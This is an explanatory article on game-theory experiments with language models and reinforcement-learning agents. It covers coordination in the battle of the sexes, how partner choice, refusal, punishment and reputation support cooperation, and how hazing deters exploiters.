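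The failure persisted when Akata and colleagues relabelled the options, changed their order, replaced points with dollars or coins, and presented the game as a cooking competition. When they gradually shifted the payoffs from favouring one option to favouring the other, GPT-4 just switched to the newly favoured option and kept choosing it.

GPT-4 could nevertheless recognise the pattern, although the original prompt did not get it to use this ability. Asked to predict its partner's next move, it got the alternation right from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it saw the same history as an outsider. Akata and colleagues therefore asked it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, which they call social chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 then began to alternate in round 5 and met its partner in eight rounds out of ten, which works out at 71 points.

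Akata and colleagues also recruited 195 people to play ten rounds of each game. Participants knew their opponent might be a person or a program, but it was always GPT-4, either in its basic form or asked to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. In the battle of the sexes, people coordinated more often with the version that predicted first, and they scored more (regression estimate 0.74, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 1.15). In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not clearly change.

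People were also more likely to take the version that predicted first for a human. The paper estimates that effect at 0.54, which is outside its confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.42, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

In Helmholtz Munich's *AI Meets Game Theory*, Akata says this kind of research is heading towards an AI that can encourage patients to stay on their medication or support someone through anxiety. Choosing between J and F for ten rounds is much simpler than either task, but the experiment shows that a small change in how a model reaches its decision can affect how well a person does when playing with it.

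### What newer models do

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the GPT-4 result to argue that language models do badly at coordination. For the prisoner's dilemma, it relies on a different study, in which three models cooperated at least as much as a typical human player. Later models have had more mixed results on coordination. When *FAIRGAME* (2025) had models play the battle of the sexes repeatedly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended close to perfect coordination, GPT-4o reached a moderate level, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

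In theory, the partners can coordinate if one announces a choice and the other believes it. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that the effect of communication depended on the model and the language. Llama 4 agents often did slightly better without messages in English and Arabic, especially when they played only once. The researchers cut the number of runs for this game to save computing costs, so small differences between conditions may not mean much.

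In the widest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including the battle of the sexes. Coordination rates ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85, whereas cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. So how often a model cooperates seems to be a poor guide to how well it coordinates. But the coordination figures pool several games, and a model could score well by succeeding in games where both players want the same thing. The figures do not measure how often a recent model takes turns with a partner who wants something else.

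*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had models play against copies of themselves, with nothing to tell the two copies apart. Identical reasoning helped when both players wanted the same outcome, but it left some models far below the equilibrium benchmark in the battle of the sexes, because both copies tended to make the same decision. The players miss each other if both insist on their own favourite or if both give way. Two people whose assistants run on the same model could have this problem even if both assistants were trying to be accommodating.

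### Four kinds of couple

Cendales, López-Montenegro and Guerrero-Sierra (2025), in *Love, culture, rationality, and learning in repeated games*, a theoretical article in Frontiers in Sociology, use a similar game to model romantic partners. Instead of an evening out, each partner chooses between two "life projects", a and b. The first partner identifies more with a, the second with b, and each partner's two identification values add up to 1. If partner i chooses project x, the payoff is

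uᵢ(x) if the other partner j chooses differently

uᵢ(x) + kᵢ · uⱼ(x) if both choose x

Here uᵢ(x) is how strongly partner i identifies with the project, and the empathy coefficient kᵢ sets how much the other partner's identification adds to i's payoff. Unlike in the classic game, a partner who goes alone still gets some payoff.

The partners learn by fictitious play. Each tracks how often the other has chosen a, treats that frequency as the probability that the other will choose a next, and picks the option with the higher expected payoff. Cendales and colleagues ran this for 1,000 rounds with four sets of numbers, each meant to represent a cultural idea of love.

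| Couple | Identification with own favourite and with the other project | Empathy coefficients | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtly | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1,000,000 for both | Apart, usually each on the other's favourite |
| Hedonist | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 for both | Apart, usually each on their own favourite |
| Patriarchal | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 for the man, 1,000,000 for the woman | Together on the man's favourite |
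| Well-balanced | 0.5 and 0.5 | 10 for both | Together or apart, depending on their first guesses |

The payoffs explain much of the couples' behaviour. A hedonist who joins the other partner's favourite project gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, compared with 0.90 for pursuing their own favourite alone. The gain is so small that hedonists join only if they are almost certain the other won't come to them. For a courtly lover, being together is worth about 900,000 on the other's favourite and about 100,000 on their own, so they pursue the other's favourite unless they think there is at least a 90 per cent chance of meeting on their own. In the patriarchal couple, the woman has the courtly lover's motive to give way and the man has the hedonist's motive to keep to his own favourite, so they meet on his project almost immediately.

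The learning method explains why the courtly and hedonist couples never meet. Suppose each partner chooses the other's favourite in the first round, so they miss each other. Both now remember a partner who always does that, so both switch to their own favourite and miss again. Their memories, preferences and empathy always mirror each other, so their decisions do too, and they never choose the same evening. The same would happen with any empathy coefficient, as long as both partners had the same one and missed each other in the first round. The two identical language models had the same problem, but this case is simple enough to prove.

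In Cendales and colleagues' courtly and hedonist simulations, the long-run share of each partner's choices approaches the mixed equilibrium. This contradicts their statement that this kind of learning leads to one of the equilibria in which the partners choose the same project. Even the mixed equilibrium makes the couple look better off than they are, because two courtly lovers who randomised independently at those rates would meet in 18 per cent of rounds, while the learners never meet.

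The well-balanced couple is supposed to show that equals stay together. In four of the eight reported simulations, the partners settle on a shared project in the first round, but in the other four they are still failing to coordinate in round 1,000. This couple also has no conflict to resolve, because neither partner prefers either project. The model therefore provides little evidence about equals who want different things, the situation the battle of the sexes was meant to capture.

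Fictitious play also cannot learn to take turns, because it records how often a partner made each choice but not in what order. Against the alternating program in Akata and colleagues' experiment, a fictitious player would pick its favourite in every round, because the program would have chosen that option at least half the time. GPT-4 also picked its favourite in every round, even though it had the full sequence in its prompt and could predict the next move.

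The payoffs are also hard to interpret as wellbeing. Cendales and colleagues describe the patriarchal woman's position as one of submission and abuse, but her subordination appears only in the text. The model counts her devotion as happiness, so she receives about 900,000 points a round and the man receives 0.99. Cendales and colleagues acknowledge that the model simplifies by assuming two fixed projects, constant empathy and full knowledge of each other's preferences, and they present the results as theoretical possibilities rather than descriptions of real couples. They interpret a persistent mismatch as separation, death or loss, but neither partner in the simulation can leave, and even couples who never meet keep playing for all 1,000 rounds.

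## Choosing and refusing partners on their record

The couples described so far could not look for better partners. Stanley, Ashlock and Tesfatsion (1994), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Choice and Refusal of Partners*, let players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma approach whoever they expected the most from and turn down anyone who had treated them badly. Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues describe a slightly simpler version in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*. They had situations like dating in mind, where people pair up with their first choice or with somebody who approaches them. People risk the shame of refusal when they make an offer but lose nothing when they receive one.

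### Offers, refusals and being left alone

The standard game has 30 players and lasts 150 rounds. Every player keeps an estimate of what a game with each of the others would pay. All estimates start at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Each round goes as follows:

1. Each player makes an offer to the player it expects most from, provided that it expects at least 1.6 points. Ties go to a random draw.
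2. Each player refuses offers from anyone it expects less than 1.6 from, and has to accept all the others. A popular player may therefore play several games in one round.
3. Each pair that has agreed plays one prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player whose offer meets a refusal gets 1 point. A "wallflower", who neither makes nor accepts an offer, gets 1.6.
4. Players update their estimates for whoever they have just dealt with:

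new estimate = 0.7 × old estimate + 0.3 × latest payoff

Players refuse a partner when they expect a lower payoff from playing with that partner than from being alone. Being alone has a higher payoff than mutual defection but a much lower one than mutual cooperation. The update rule determines how long a player tolerates a bad partner.

| Games with this partner | Estimate if the partner exploits a cooperator every time | Estimate if both always defect |
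|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 1.47 (refuses from now on) | 1.98 |
| 3 | | 1.69 |
| 4 | | 1.48 (refuses from now on) |

A refusal lasts for the rest of the tournament. The refuser gets no payoff from turning a player down, so its estimate of that player never changes and the player has no way to make amends.

Suppose one player always defects and the other 29 always cooperate. Each cooperator tolerates two defections and then refuses, so the defector can collect 5 points at most 58 times. At least 92 of its 150 offers are refused and earn 1 point each. It therefore averages at most 2.55, while the cooperators average at least 2.96. With random pairing and no refusals, the defector would have averaged 5. Smucker, Stanley and Ashlock (1994), in *Analyzing Social Network Structures in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, make the general point that choice helps defectors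 find victims, but refusal lets the victims protect themselves, even if they never defect in return.

The protection is weaker against a more patient exploiter. An agent that defects in every third game against an unconditional cooperator never pushes the victim's estimate below 1.6. The exploiter averages 3.67 points per game and the victim 2. The victim would rather play with others, but still has to accept the exploiter's offers. According to Ashlock and colleagues, the original study found predators that formed long relationships with their victims by staying within what the victims would tolerate.

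Within a tournament, players learn only whom to approach and whom to refuse. Each plays by a fixed program with up to 16 internal states, which reacts to what a partner has done so far. After the 150 rounds, the 20 players with the highest average payoffs survive, and mutated recombinations of their programs replace the other ten. Better programs therefore spread by selection over many generations.

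Stanley and colleagues found that cooperation emerged faster when agents could choose and refuse partners than when everyone had to play everyone else. Ashlock and colleagues compared choice and refusal with random pairing in 40 runs of 500 generations each. Many of the randomly paired populations got stuck at various levels below full cooperation. With choice and refusal, nearly every population ended up either cooperating fully or defecting about once in each pairing and cooperating after that. Smucker and colleagues report that pairs in a fully cooperative population played only about 10 games on average, whereas the usual tournaments forced each pair to play 150.

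Players in this game don't know how a potential partner has treated anyone else. The lone defector above can therefore cheat all 29 cooperators in turn, and it fails only because it runs out of new ones. In a population too large to exhaust, it would earn 5 points twice against each victim, be refused twice and move on. That averages 3 points per attempt, the same as cooperating. Private records were enough here because the population was small, but Ashlock and colleagues note that defectors in a large one may escape punishment by moving from partner to partner.

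### Populations that stop playing

Choice and refusal can also leave every player without a partner, as happened in some runs when Ashlock and colleagues raised the payoff for a refused offer from 1 to 2.75. The players defected against each other four times, as in the table, and then received only wallflower payoffs. Whenever mutation produced a more cooperative player, the others exploited it and collected the high refusal payoffs, and it soon died out.

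It also happened when players gave more weight to their latest experience. If the old estimate has a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.7, being exploited once lowers it from 3 to 1.2, and the cooperator never plays with that partner again. In such a population, a cooperator needs other cooperators from the start. Ashlock and colleagues calculate that a random starting population of 30 contains only about 1.5 players that would always cooperate with a copy of themselves. When they doubled the population and lengthened the tournament, the wallflowers disappeared.

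Strictness seems to benefit individual players more than the population. When Ashlock and colleagues let the threshold or the memory weight evolve, players usually came to reject anyone who defected even once against a cooperator. These populations earned more than randomly paired ones but less than those with the standard, more forgiving settings.

The standard settings produced an odd cycle of their own, which Ashlock and colleagues call "Raquel and the Bobs". A Bob defects in his first game with a new partner and cooperates afterwards. Two Bobs therefore begin with a mutual defection, and each one's estimate of the other drops to 2.4. A Raquel always cooperates with Bobs. A Bob's first game with her earns him 5 points and raises his estimate of her to 3.6, so he keeps coming back. After that one bad game with each Bob, the Raquel has steady, cooperative partners and the highest score in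 the population. Raquels then multiply, which lets each Bob exploit several of them once. The Bobs overtake the Raquels and usually wipe them out, until a mutation produces another.

### Selecting a partner by its last move

Anastassacos and colleagues replaced these private estimates with a public record that shows only each agent's last move, and they used reinforcement learning instead of evolution. At the start of each round, every agent selects another, and the two play one prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The selected agent cannot refuse, and any number of agents may select the same one.

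Each agent has two neural networks. One selects a partner based on everybody's last move, and the other determines whether to cooperate based on the partner's last move. Selecting a partner earns no reward, so the first network has to learn from the games that follow.

Popularity helps agents more in Anastassacos and colleagues' game than in the choice-and-refusal game. Ashlock and colleagues ranked players by average payoff, so extra games helped only if they raised that average. Anastassacos and colleagues' agents try to maximise their total payoff, and no game has a negative payoff, so being selected more often gives an agent more chances to add to its total.

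Cooperation took about 15,000 training episodes to settle. The table follows the average course of the 14 runs.

| Episode (approximate) | What has changed |
|---|---|
| Start | Agents select partners more or less blindly and soon learn to defect |
| 2,500 | Agents have learned to pick partners who last cooperated, and mostly exploit them |
| 5,000 | Exploitation starts to fall steeply as more agents retaliate |
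| 7,500 | Mutual cooperation is rising steadily, along with tit-for-tat |
| 10,000 | Mutual cooperation overtakes exploitation, and 90 per cent of selected agents last cooperated |
| 15,000 | Most games end in mutual cooperation, and most agents play something like tit-for-tat |

At first a good record has no value, because no agent has learned to look for one. Partner choice then hurts cooperators, because defectors use it to find them. In one run that Anastassacos and colleagues examine closely, cooperators received most of the selections at episode 2,500 but earned about as much as everyone else. They kept being selected, however, and when two of them met they got 3 points each. Through random exploration, other agents discovered that cooperating could be rewarding. Once enough agents retaliated, a defector who picked a partner with a good record was more likely to get 1 point than 4.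 In the control runs with random pairing, mutual defection persisted throughout.

A simple example shows why defecting stops being worthwhile. Suppose everyone plays tit-for-tat with no defections on record, and each agent selects once and is selected once per round. An agent that defects in one game gets 4 points instead of 3. In the next round nobody selects it, so it misses a game in which it would have scored 3. The partner it selects sees the earlier defection and defects in return, so if the agent has gone back to tit-for-tat, it cooperates and gets 0 instead of 3. In total, the agent gains 1 point by defecting and loses 6 in the next round.

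The same calculation applies to an agent that defects to punish a defector. Retaliating earns it 1 point instead of 0, but its record shows only that it defected, not that it was provoked, so other agents avoid it in the next round just as they would avoid an exploiter. Unconditional cooperators don't have this problem because they always look like good partners, and they benefit when tit-for-tat players keep the number of defectors down. In the later phases, unconditional cooperators earned the most, although most agents played tit-for-tat.

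The agents' most common strategy was still to retaliate even though another strategy earned more points, which Anastassacos and colleagues call surprising. One possible reason is that the playing network receives the partner's last move but not its own agent's record. It can therefore learn only indirectly how a bad record harms the agent, while the extra point for retaliating comes immediately. If so, these agents cooperate partly because they cannot fully work out their own interests. Agents that could might all become unconditional cooperators, which a defector could then exploit again.

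### Mistakes and short records

When Anastassacos and colleagues raised the rate of random moves, the society went through its phases faster but cooperated less in the end. When they lowered it, the agents did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes. Agents need to experiment to discover cooperation, but once they have discovered it, further experiments mean defecting against partners that did nothing wrong.

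The rules may explain why these accidents do lasting harm. Suppose a tit-for-tat player defects by mistake and then selects another with a clean record. The first player cooperates because its partner cooperated last time, but the partner sees the mistake and defects. This clears the first player's record and leaves the partner with a bad one, which it passes on in its next game. Unconditional cooperators, which rely on tit-for-tat players for protection, end the chain because they cooperate even with a partner whose record is bad. That partner cooperates too, and both leave with clean records.

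A false entry in the public record would start the same kind of chain. Anastassacos and colleagues did not test this, because they gave every agent an accurate view of everyone's last move. But cooperation fell in their experiments when moves were more random, which suggests that unreliable records would reduce it too. An occasional error should do less harm in the choice-and-refusal game, because players average over their experience and one bad game still leaves the estimate at 2.1.

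A record of only one move also makes deceit possible. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) points out that an agent could cooperate now and then to attract a partner, then exploit that partner. The agents in the earlier study, which Musolesi also co-wrote, could not learn to alternate deliberately between cooperating and defecting because they did not know their own last move. Alternating would score poorly against tit-for-tat players anyway, averaging 2 points, with 4 for defecting and 0 when the next partner retaliates. Against unconditional cooperators it would average 3.5. The danger therefore depends on how many agents fail to retaliate.

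### Prisoner's Buddy: when both have to choose

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) describes Prisoner's Buddy, a game in which two agents form a pair only if they pick each other, so either can refuse the other. At every step, each agent picks another agent or nobody. Two agents who pick each other get 2 points each. If Alice picks Bob and he does not pick her, she loses 2 points and he gains 1. Picking nobody earns 0.

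Players have no separate move for cooperating or defecting, so they betray a partner by choosing someone else. Suppose Alice and Bob are a pair, and Eve persuades Alice to switch while Bob still picks Alice. Alice gets 2 points from her new partnership and 1 from Bob's unanswered choice, so she earns one point more than before until Bob stops choosing her. Bob loses 2 points for his unanswered choice, and the three players' combined score falls from 4 to 3.

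Before anyone can be betrayed, however, the agents have to find partners. Baker used five agents, so at best two pairs form and one agent is left out. If all five pick at random, an agent has a one-in-four chance that its choice picks it back. The choice then earns an average of

¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−2) = −1

which is worse than picking nobody. Baker's selfish learners formed no pairs and ended up with an average reward of zero.

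Baker's remedy was to vary which agents shared interests during training. In each episode, he divided the agents into random groups, some with only one member, and made each agent's reward a randomly weighted average of the rewards in its group. Each agent saw only a noisy version of these weights, and the amount of noise differed between agents. One agent might therefore know that it benefited from a partner's success, while the partner could hardly tell whether they shared any interests. Agents that cannot tell who shares their interests have to judge others by how they behave, and Baker expected this to teach them to reciprocate.

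The tests removed the shared rewards and the uncertainty, leaving each agent with its own score. The agents formed pairs that often lasted for the whole episode, and these pairs were more stable when training had involved more uncertainty. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way cooperated with each other, but their cooperation depended on how their partner behaved. They defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

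Baker's result requires someone to alter every agent's rewards during training, a kind of control that Anastassacos and colleagues set out to avoid. The two studies also measure different things. Prisoner's Buddy shows that agents can settle on partners and stay with them, but partners do nothing together except keep choosing each other.

A stable pair can also harm the agents outside it. Baker tried the same training in Oasis, a simulated physical world where three agents fight over food that is only enough for two. Two of them tended to team up, and in some settings one agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode. The trained agents died less often overall than selfish ones, whose deaths were spread fairly evenly.

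### Reputations that agents work out for themselves

Baker also tested whether agents could judge a partner by watching it play with others. At each step, two of three agents played a prisoner's dilemma while the third watched. Each agent had a neural network with a memory and had to learn what to remember, without receiving any reputation scores.

In one test, an agent only watched until the last step, then played with a partner programmed either to always cooperate or to always defect. Agents trained with uncertain loyalties usually treated the partner as the partner had treated others. Selfish agents never learned to do this, and neither did agents trained with shared rewards but no uncertainty.

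A harder test posed the problem that agents cannot solve with a record of last moves. An agent first played with a trained partner for a few steps, then watched that partner face a constant defector, and then played with both. Ideally, the agent would defect against the defector and keep cooperating with its old partner, whatever that partner had done to the defector. The agents cooperated more with the old partner, by up to 60 per cent in some runs, but far from reliably. They improved a lot when Baker had them train more often against earlier versions of themselves, which exposed them to more varied behaviour.

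The agents learned these reputations, but their observations were still accurate and took no effort to obtain. There were only three agents, and each watched every game. In a larger society, an agent would miss most games and have to rely on what others told it.

### Does punishment work better?

Dasgupta and Musolesi give their agents another way to deal with defectors, which is to punish them. In populations of five, every agent selects a partner at the start of each episode. The partner cannot refuse, and the two play ten rounds. After each round, agents may punish their own partner (direct punishment), a player in somebody else's game (third-party punishment), or either, depending on the experiment. Agents in control populations have random partners.

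The record is a running total that everyone can see, rather than the last move. The rules of the game distinguish punishing a defector from punishing a cooperator in this record, so the agents don't have to make that distinction themselves.

| Action | Change in reputation | Cost or gain to the agent, apart from the game's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | +1 | none |
| Defects | −1 | none |
| Punishes a defector | +2 | −3 in one version, +2 in the other |
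| Punishes a cooperator | −3 | −10 |

A punished agent always loses 3 points. An agent that punishes a defector improves its reputation, whereas Anastassacos and colleagues' agents damaged theirs by retaliating. However, the new score doesn't distinguish an agent that defects and then punishes a partner for defecting from one that cooperates and doesn't punish, because both gain 1 point of reputation overall.

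When agents lost 3 points for punishing a defector, no population learned to cooperate, with or without partner selection, and the agents did not learn to punish. Everyone benefits when someone punishes a defector, but each agent does better if it leaves the punishing to others, and the prospect of a better reputation was not enough to change that.

This failure is hard to reconcile with the earlier success of partner selection, since these agents could also choose partners and had a fuller record to judge them by. Dasgupta and Musolesi used smaller populations and longer pairings. They also trained their agents for only 2,000 episodes, when Anastassacos and colleagues' agents were still mostly defecting. This is weak evidence that they trained too briefly, because an episode does not contain the same amount of experience in both studies, and Dasgupta and Musolesi say they found in trials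 that 2,000 episodes were enough. Their result does show that adding partner choice and a public reputation to a group of selfish learners does not guarantee cooperation.

When punishing a defector earned the punisher 2 points, every population learned to cooperate. Third-party punishment produced somewhat more cooperation than direct punishment, and the two together produced the most, in the fewest episodes. Populations with direct punishment nevertheless earned the most in total, especially if they could also select partners, mainly because they learned to stop punishing cooperators. Populations with third-party punishment never fully did. Punishing a cooperator lowers the pair's combined score by 13 points, compared with 1 point for punishing a defector, where the punisher gains 2 and the target loses 3.

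Partner selection made a smaller difference in these experiments. Under direct punishment, it raised cooperation and made it steadier. Under third-party punishment, it slightly slowed learning, perhaps because the agents had more to learn. In every population with partner selection, agents came to choose cooperators nearly every time, so they could read the record well enough. They started cooperating because agents were rewarded for punishing, and someone outside the game had to provide that reward and define who deserved punishment.

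More information did not always help. Dasgupta and Musolesi found that third-party punishers did best when they judged only the players' latest moves, and that defection prevailed when punishers could also see reputations. For agents deciding whether to cooperate, seeing reputations was useful under third-party punishment but not under direct punishment.

Dasgupta and Musolesi assume that gossip about every agent is complete and honest, so no agent can slander a rival or hide a defection. They list this assumption among the study's limitations. A few false entries would probably distort their running total less than they would distort a record of one move. But old moves never drop out of the total. An agent that defects for its first 350 episodes, about as long as defection lasted under direct punishment, has a reputation of around −3,500 if it has not punished anyone, and needs about 3,500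 rounds of cooperation to get back to zero. An agent with an equally long record of cooperation could exploit its partners for hundreds of rounds before its score looked bad, and each partner would have to stay for all ten rounds of the episode.

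## Staying with a partner or leaving

Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents had to stay with a bad partner for ten rounds. The freedom to leave after any round would protect a cooperator but also help a defector escape retaliation.

Researchers study this trade-off by adding an exit to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two agents play a round, and each then decides whether to stay or leave. If both stay, they play each other again. If either leaves, both become free, and the program pairs the free agents at random for the next round. If no other agents are free, the same two are paired again. Agents therefore cannot look for a cooperator, which they can do when they select partners from a public record.

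An agent that bases its decision only on the partner's last move can follow one of four rules:

| Rule | Partner cooperated | Partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | Stay | Stay |
| Out-for-tat | Stay | Leave |
| Reverse out-for-tat | Leave | Stay |
| Always switch | Leave | Leave |

### Learning to play and to leave

Earlier studies had found that cooperation could survive in this game if every agent had to follow out-for-tat. Leung and Turrini (2024) asked whether selfish agents would learn that rule by themselves in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*. They trained 20 Q-learners in episodes of 20 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and ran the simulation 20 times. Each agent sees its current partner's last move, even if the partner made that move against another agent. If an agent defects and then leaves, its next partner therefore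 sees the defection, and a tit-for-tat player will defect against it in their first game.

For the first 500 episodes, the agents learn to defect and often change partners. Over the next 2,500, more of them learn to stay, some with everybody and some only with cooperators. The few agents that cooperate or play tit-for-tat can then stay paired with each other. By about episode 20,000, most agents follow out-for-tat or always stay, and mutual cooperation is overtaking mutual defection. Cooperation reaches nearly 80 per cent by episode 100,000 and levels off at about 85 per cent in longer runs. In control runs with random pairing, defection becomes dominant.

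The agents learn when to leave before they learn to cooperate. Leung and Turrini's explanation is that out-for-tat, the rule of staying with cooperators and leaving defectors, is easier to learn. An agent benefits from keeping a cooperator whether it means to cooperate with it or exploit it, and loses nothing by leaving a defector. Cooperating means giving up 2 points now for the sake of later rounds, which is worthwhile only if good partners stay. When Leung and Turrini imposed out-for-tat from the start, cooperation rose sooner but ended at a similar level, a little over 80 per cent.

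These labels describe what an agent prefers, but agents don't always act on their preferences. They pick each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's estimated reward. If two estimates differ by 1 point, the agent picks the lower-rated action 27 per cent of the time, and if they differ by 3 points, 5 per cent of the time. An agent that Leung and Turrini classify as an unconditional cooperator will therefore sometimes defect, and a contented partner will sometimes leave. Leung and Turrini warn that pairs may settle down less well if agents instead make random moves at a fixed rate, as Anastassacos and colleagues' agents did.

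### What loyalty means here

Some of these agents follow the always-stay rule, which means they keep a tie whatever the other agent does. Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini (2024) call them loyal in *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*. A loyal agent in this sense has no special attachment to one partner and does not repay past kindness. An agent that stays with a proven cooperator but would leave a defector is following out-for-tat, so it does not count as loyal.

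The game has 1,000 agents in a network, each with 30 neighbours on average. An agent plays the same move against all its neighbours. It uses Q-learning only to decide whether to cut a tie. It changes its move by copying a neighbour, and is more likely to do so if that neighbour earns more. When either agent cuts a tie, one of the two, chosen at random, gets a new random neighbour, and the other gets no replacement from that decision. The parameter W is the average number of decisions about ties that agents make for each decision about copying.

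In the hardest version of the dilemma, the payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting a cooperator and −1 for being exploited. More than 90 per cent of the agents learn out-for-tat early on, whatever the pace. If W is high enough, cooperators leave their defecting neighbours in time, cooperation spreads to everyone, and nearly all agents keep to out-for-tat. If W is too low, agents copy successful defectors before the cooperators can leave them. Defection then spreads, and some agents go back to always staying.

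Leung and colleagues explain this return to loyalty with the saying "better the devil you know than the devil you don't know". When most agents defect, an agent that leaves one defector will probably meet another. Their payoffs suggest a slightly different reason. Suppose a share x of the population cooperates. A defector that keeps a defecting neighbour gets 0. If it cuts the tie, it has an even chance of getting a new neighbour, which would give it 2x on average, so its expected payoff is x. A cooperator with a defecting neighbour gets −1 by staying and an average of x − ½ by cutting the tie. Neither does worse by leaving, but the defector's gain disappears as x approaches 0. Agents in a defecting population may therefore stay loyal because the difference in payoff between staying and leaving is too small to learn from.

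The main evidence for the title's claim that agents "need to unlearn loyalty" is that loyalty disappears where cooperation becomes complete. That alone does not show which causes the other, and Leung and colleagues write that the two develop together. Their experiment imposing out-for-tat is more informative, because cooperation then took hold at a slower pace of rewiring. At a very fast pace, however, the imposed rule backfired because cooperators cut off defectors so thoroughly that some ended up in isolated pairs. The game does not let an agent cut its last tie, so these defectors met only each other and had no cooperator to copy.

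Loyalty does less harm in other games. In Leung and Turrini's pairs, many agents were still always staying with their partners when cooperation reached 85 per cent. A loyal agent there has only one partner and can defect in response to a defection. In the network, it plays the same move against everyone, and a defector can exploit 30 loyal neighbours at once and look successful enough for others to copy.

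### Meeting a stranger

In Leung and Turrini's earlier study, new partners could see an exploiter's last move. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) removes this record, so new partners know nothing about each other. It keeps the earlier study's 20 agents, 20 rounds, payoffs and 20 simulations. Each agent learns one policy for its first game with a partner and another for later games, when it can respond to the partner's last move. It also learns separately whether to leave after the first game and after later ones.

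The learning rule differs slightly from ordinary Q-learning. At the end of an episode, an agent updates its estimate for each decision it made:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [G − Q(s, a)]

Here α is 0.05 and G is the total reward the agent earned from that decision until the end of the episode. A decision to stay after a bad first game therefore gets credit for any cooperation that follows.

Cooperation takes far longer to develop than it did with visible records. Russell and colleagues divide the process into five phases.

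| Episodes | First game with a partner | Later games with the same partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | Agents learn to defect, then to stay or to leave only a cooperator | Always-defect and tit-for-tat begin to emerge, and most agents leave |
| 100 to 10,000 | Little changes | Defection grows, and agents start to learn out-for-tat |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Little changes | Out-for-tat becomes the main rule for leaving |
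| 100,000 to 1 million | Little changes | Unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat displace always-defect |
| After 1 million | Most agents defect, then stay | Most agents cooperate or play tit-for-tat, and stay or follow out-for-tat |

When every stranger defects, it makes sense for an agent to stay with a partner who has just defected. If it leaves, it will only face another first defection, and it must stay to reach the later games, where a partner may cooperate. Reverse out-for-tat is the greedier response. If a new partner naively cooperates, the agent takes its 5 points and leaves before the partner can retaliate. Lasting pairs therefore usually begin with both partners defecting. Researchers call this opening a hazing period because both partners have to go through it before they can cooperate.

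Getting from defection to cooperation requires some forgiveness. A tit-for-tat player defects in the second game because its partner defected in the first. Two such players keep defecting until one of them leaves or makes a random move, whereas two unconditional cooperators cooperate from the second game. When a tit-for-tat player is paired with an unconditional cooperator, it exploits the cooperator in the second game and cooperates from the third, provided that the cooperator has not left. Over 20 rounds, the tit-for-tat player then earns 60 points, while the cooperator, whose forgiveness made cooperation possible, earns 55.

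Cooperation reaches 75 per cent after 5 million episodes and stays near there, while about 25 per cent of agents still switch partners after each round. All agents meet a stranger in the first round, and if a quarter of them do so in each of the other 19, about 29 per cent of all games are first meetings. If those games end in defection, cooperation can reach only about 71 per cent, which is close to the observed level. This rough estimate suggests that most of the missing cooperation comes from agents starting over with new partners, and that pairs who stay together seldom betray each other.

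### The arithmetic of hazing

Hazing makes it costly to start over, which should deter an agent from exploiting one partner after another. Whether it costs enough depends on the payoffs and on how long the hazing lasts. Suppose that new partners always defect for h rounds and then cooperate. An agent that stays with one partner for 20 rounds averages

[h + 3(20 − h)] / 20

An exploiter sits through the same h rounds, defects once against a partner who has begun to cooperate, and leaves. If it always finds a fresh partner willing to cooperate after the hazing, it averages

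(h + 5) / (h + 1)

| Hazing rounds | Staying | Exploiting and leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

One round of hazing removes most, but not all, of the exploiter's advantage. The staying agent averages (1 + 19 × 3)/20 = 2.9, and the exploiter averages (1 + 5)/2 = 3. Staying would still average less in a longer relationship, because its average approaches 3 but never reaches it. With a second round of hazing, staying is clearly better. If exploiting a cooperator earned 4 points instead of 5, as in Anastassacos and colleagues' game, the exploiter would average only 2.5 and one round would be enough.

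Russell and colleagues mention a related limit in a two-player version of the game, where any departure from the agreed sequence returns both players to the start. With only two stages, that version has no cooperative equilibrium at these payoffs. Yet their population cooperates most of the time after a single round of hazing, so something else must be deterring exploiters.

The likely answer is that a fresh, willing partner is hard to find. In the simulation that Russell and colleagues examine most closely, the cooperators have paired up with each other by episode 5 million, and the remaining defectors can exploit only one another. Suppose an exploiter's next partner will cooperate after hazing with probability p, and will otherwise defect again. Its average over the two rounds is

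[1 + 5p + (1 − p)] / 2 = 1 + 2p

Leaving beats the 2.9 points for staying only if p is above 0.95. If one new partner in ten is another defector, the exploiter averages 2.8 points by leaving and would do better to stay.

This deterrent depends on other defectors being around. If everyone else has settled into a pair, an exploiter that leaves its partner frees only the two of them, so the program pairs them again as strangers. The exploiter can then repeat the same two rounds with the same victim. As long as the victim keeps cooperating after the hazing, the exploiter collects 60 points in an episode, against 58 for a settled cooperator. Exploiting others therefore scores highest when hardly any other agents are doing it, which may be why a few defectors survive in these populations.

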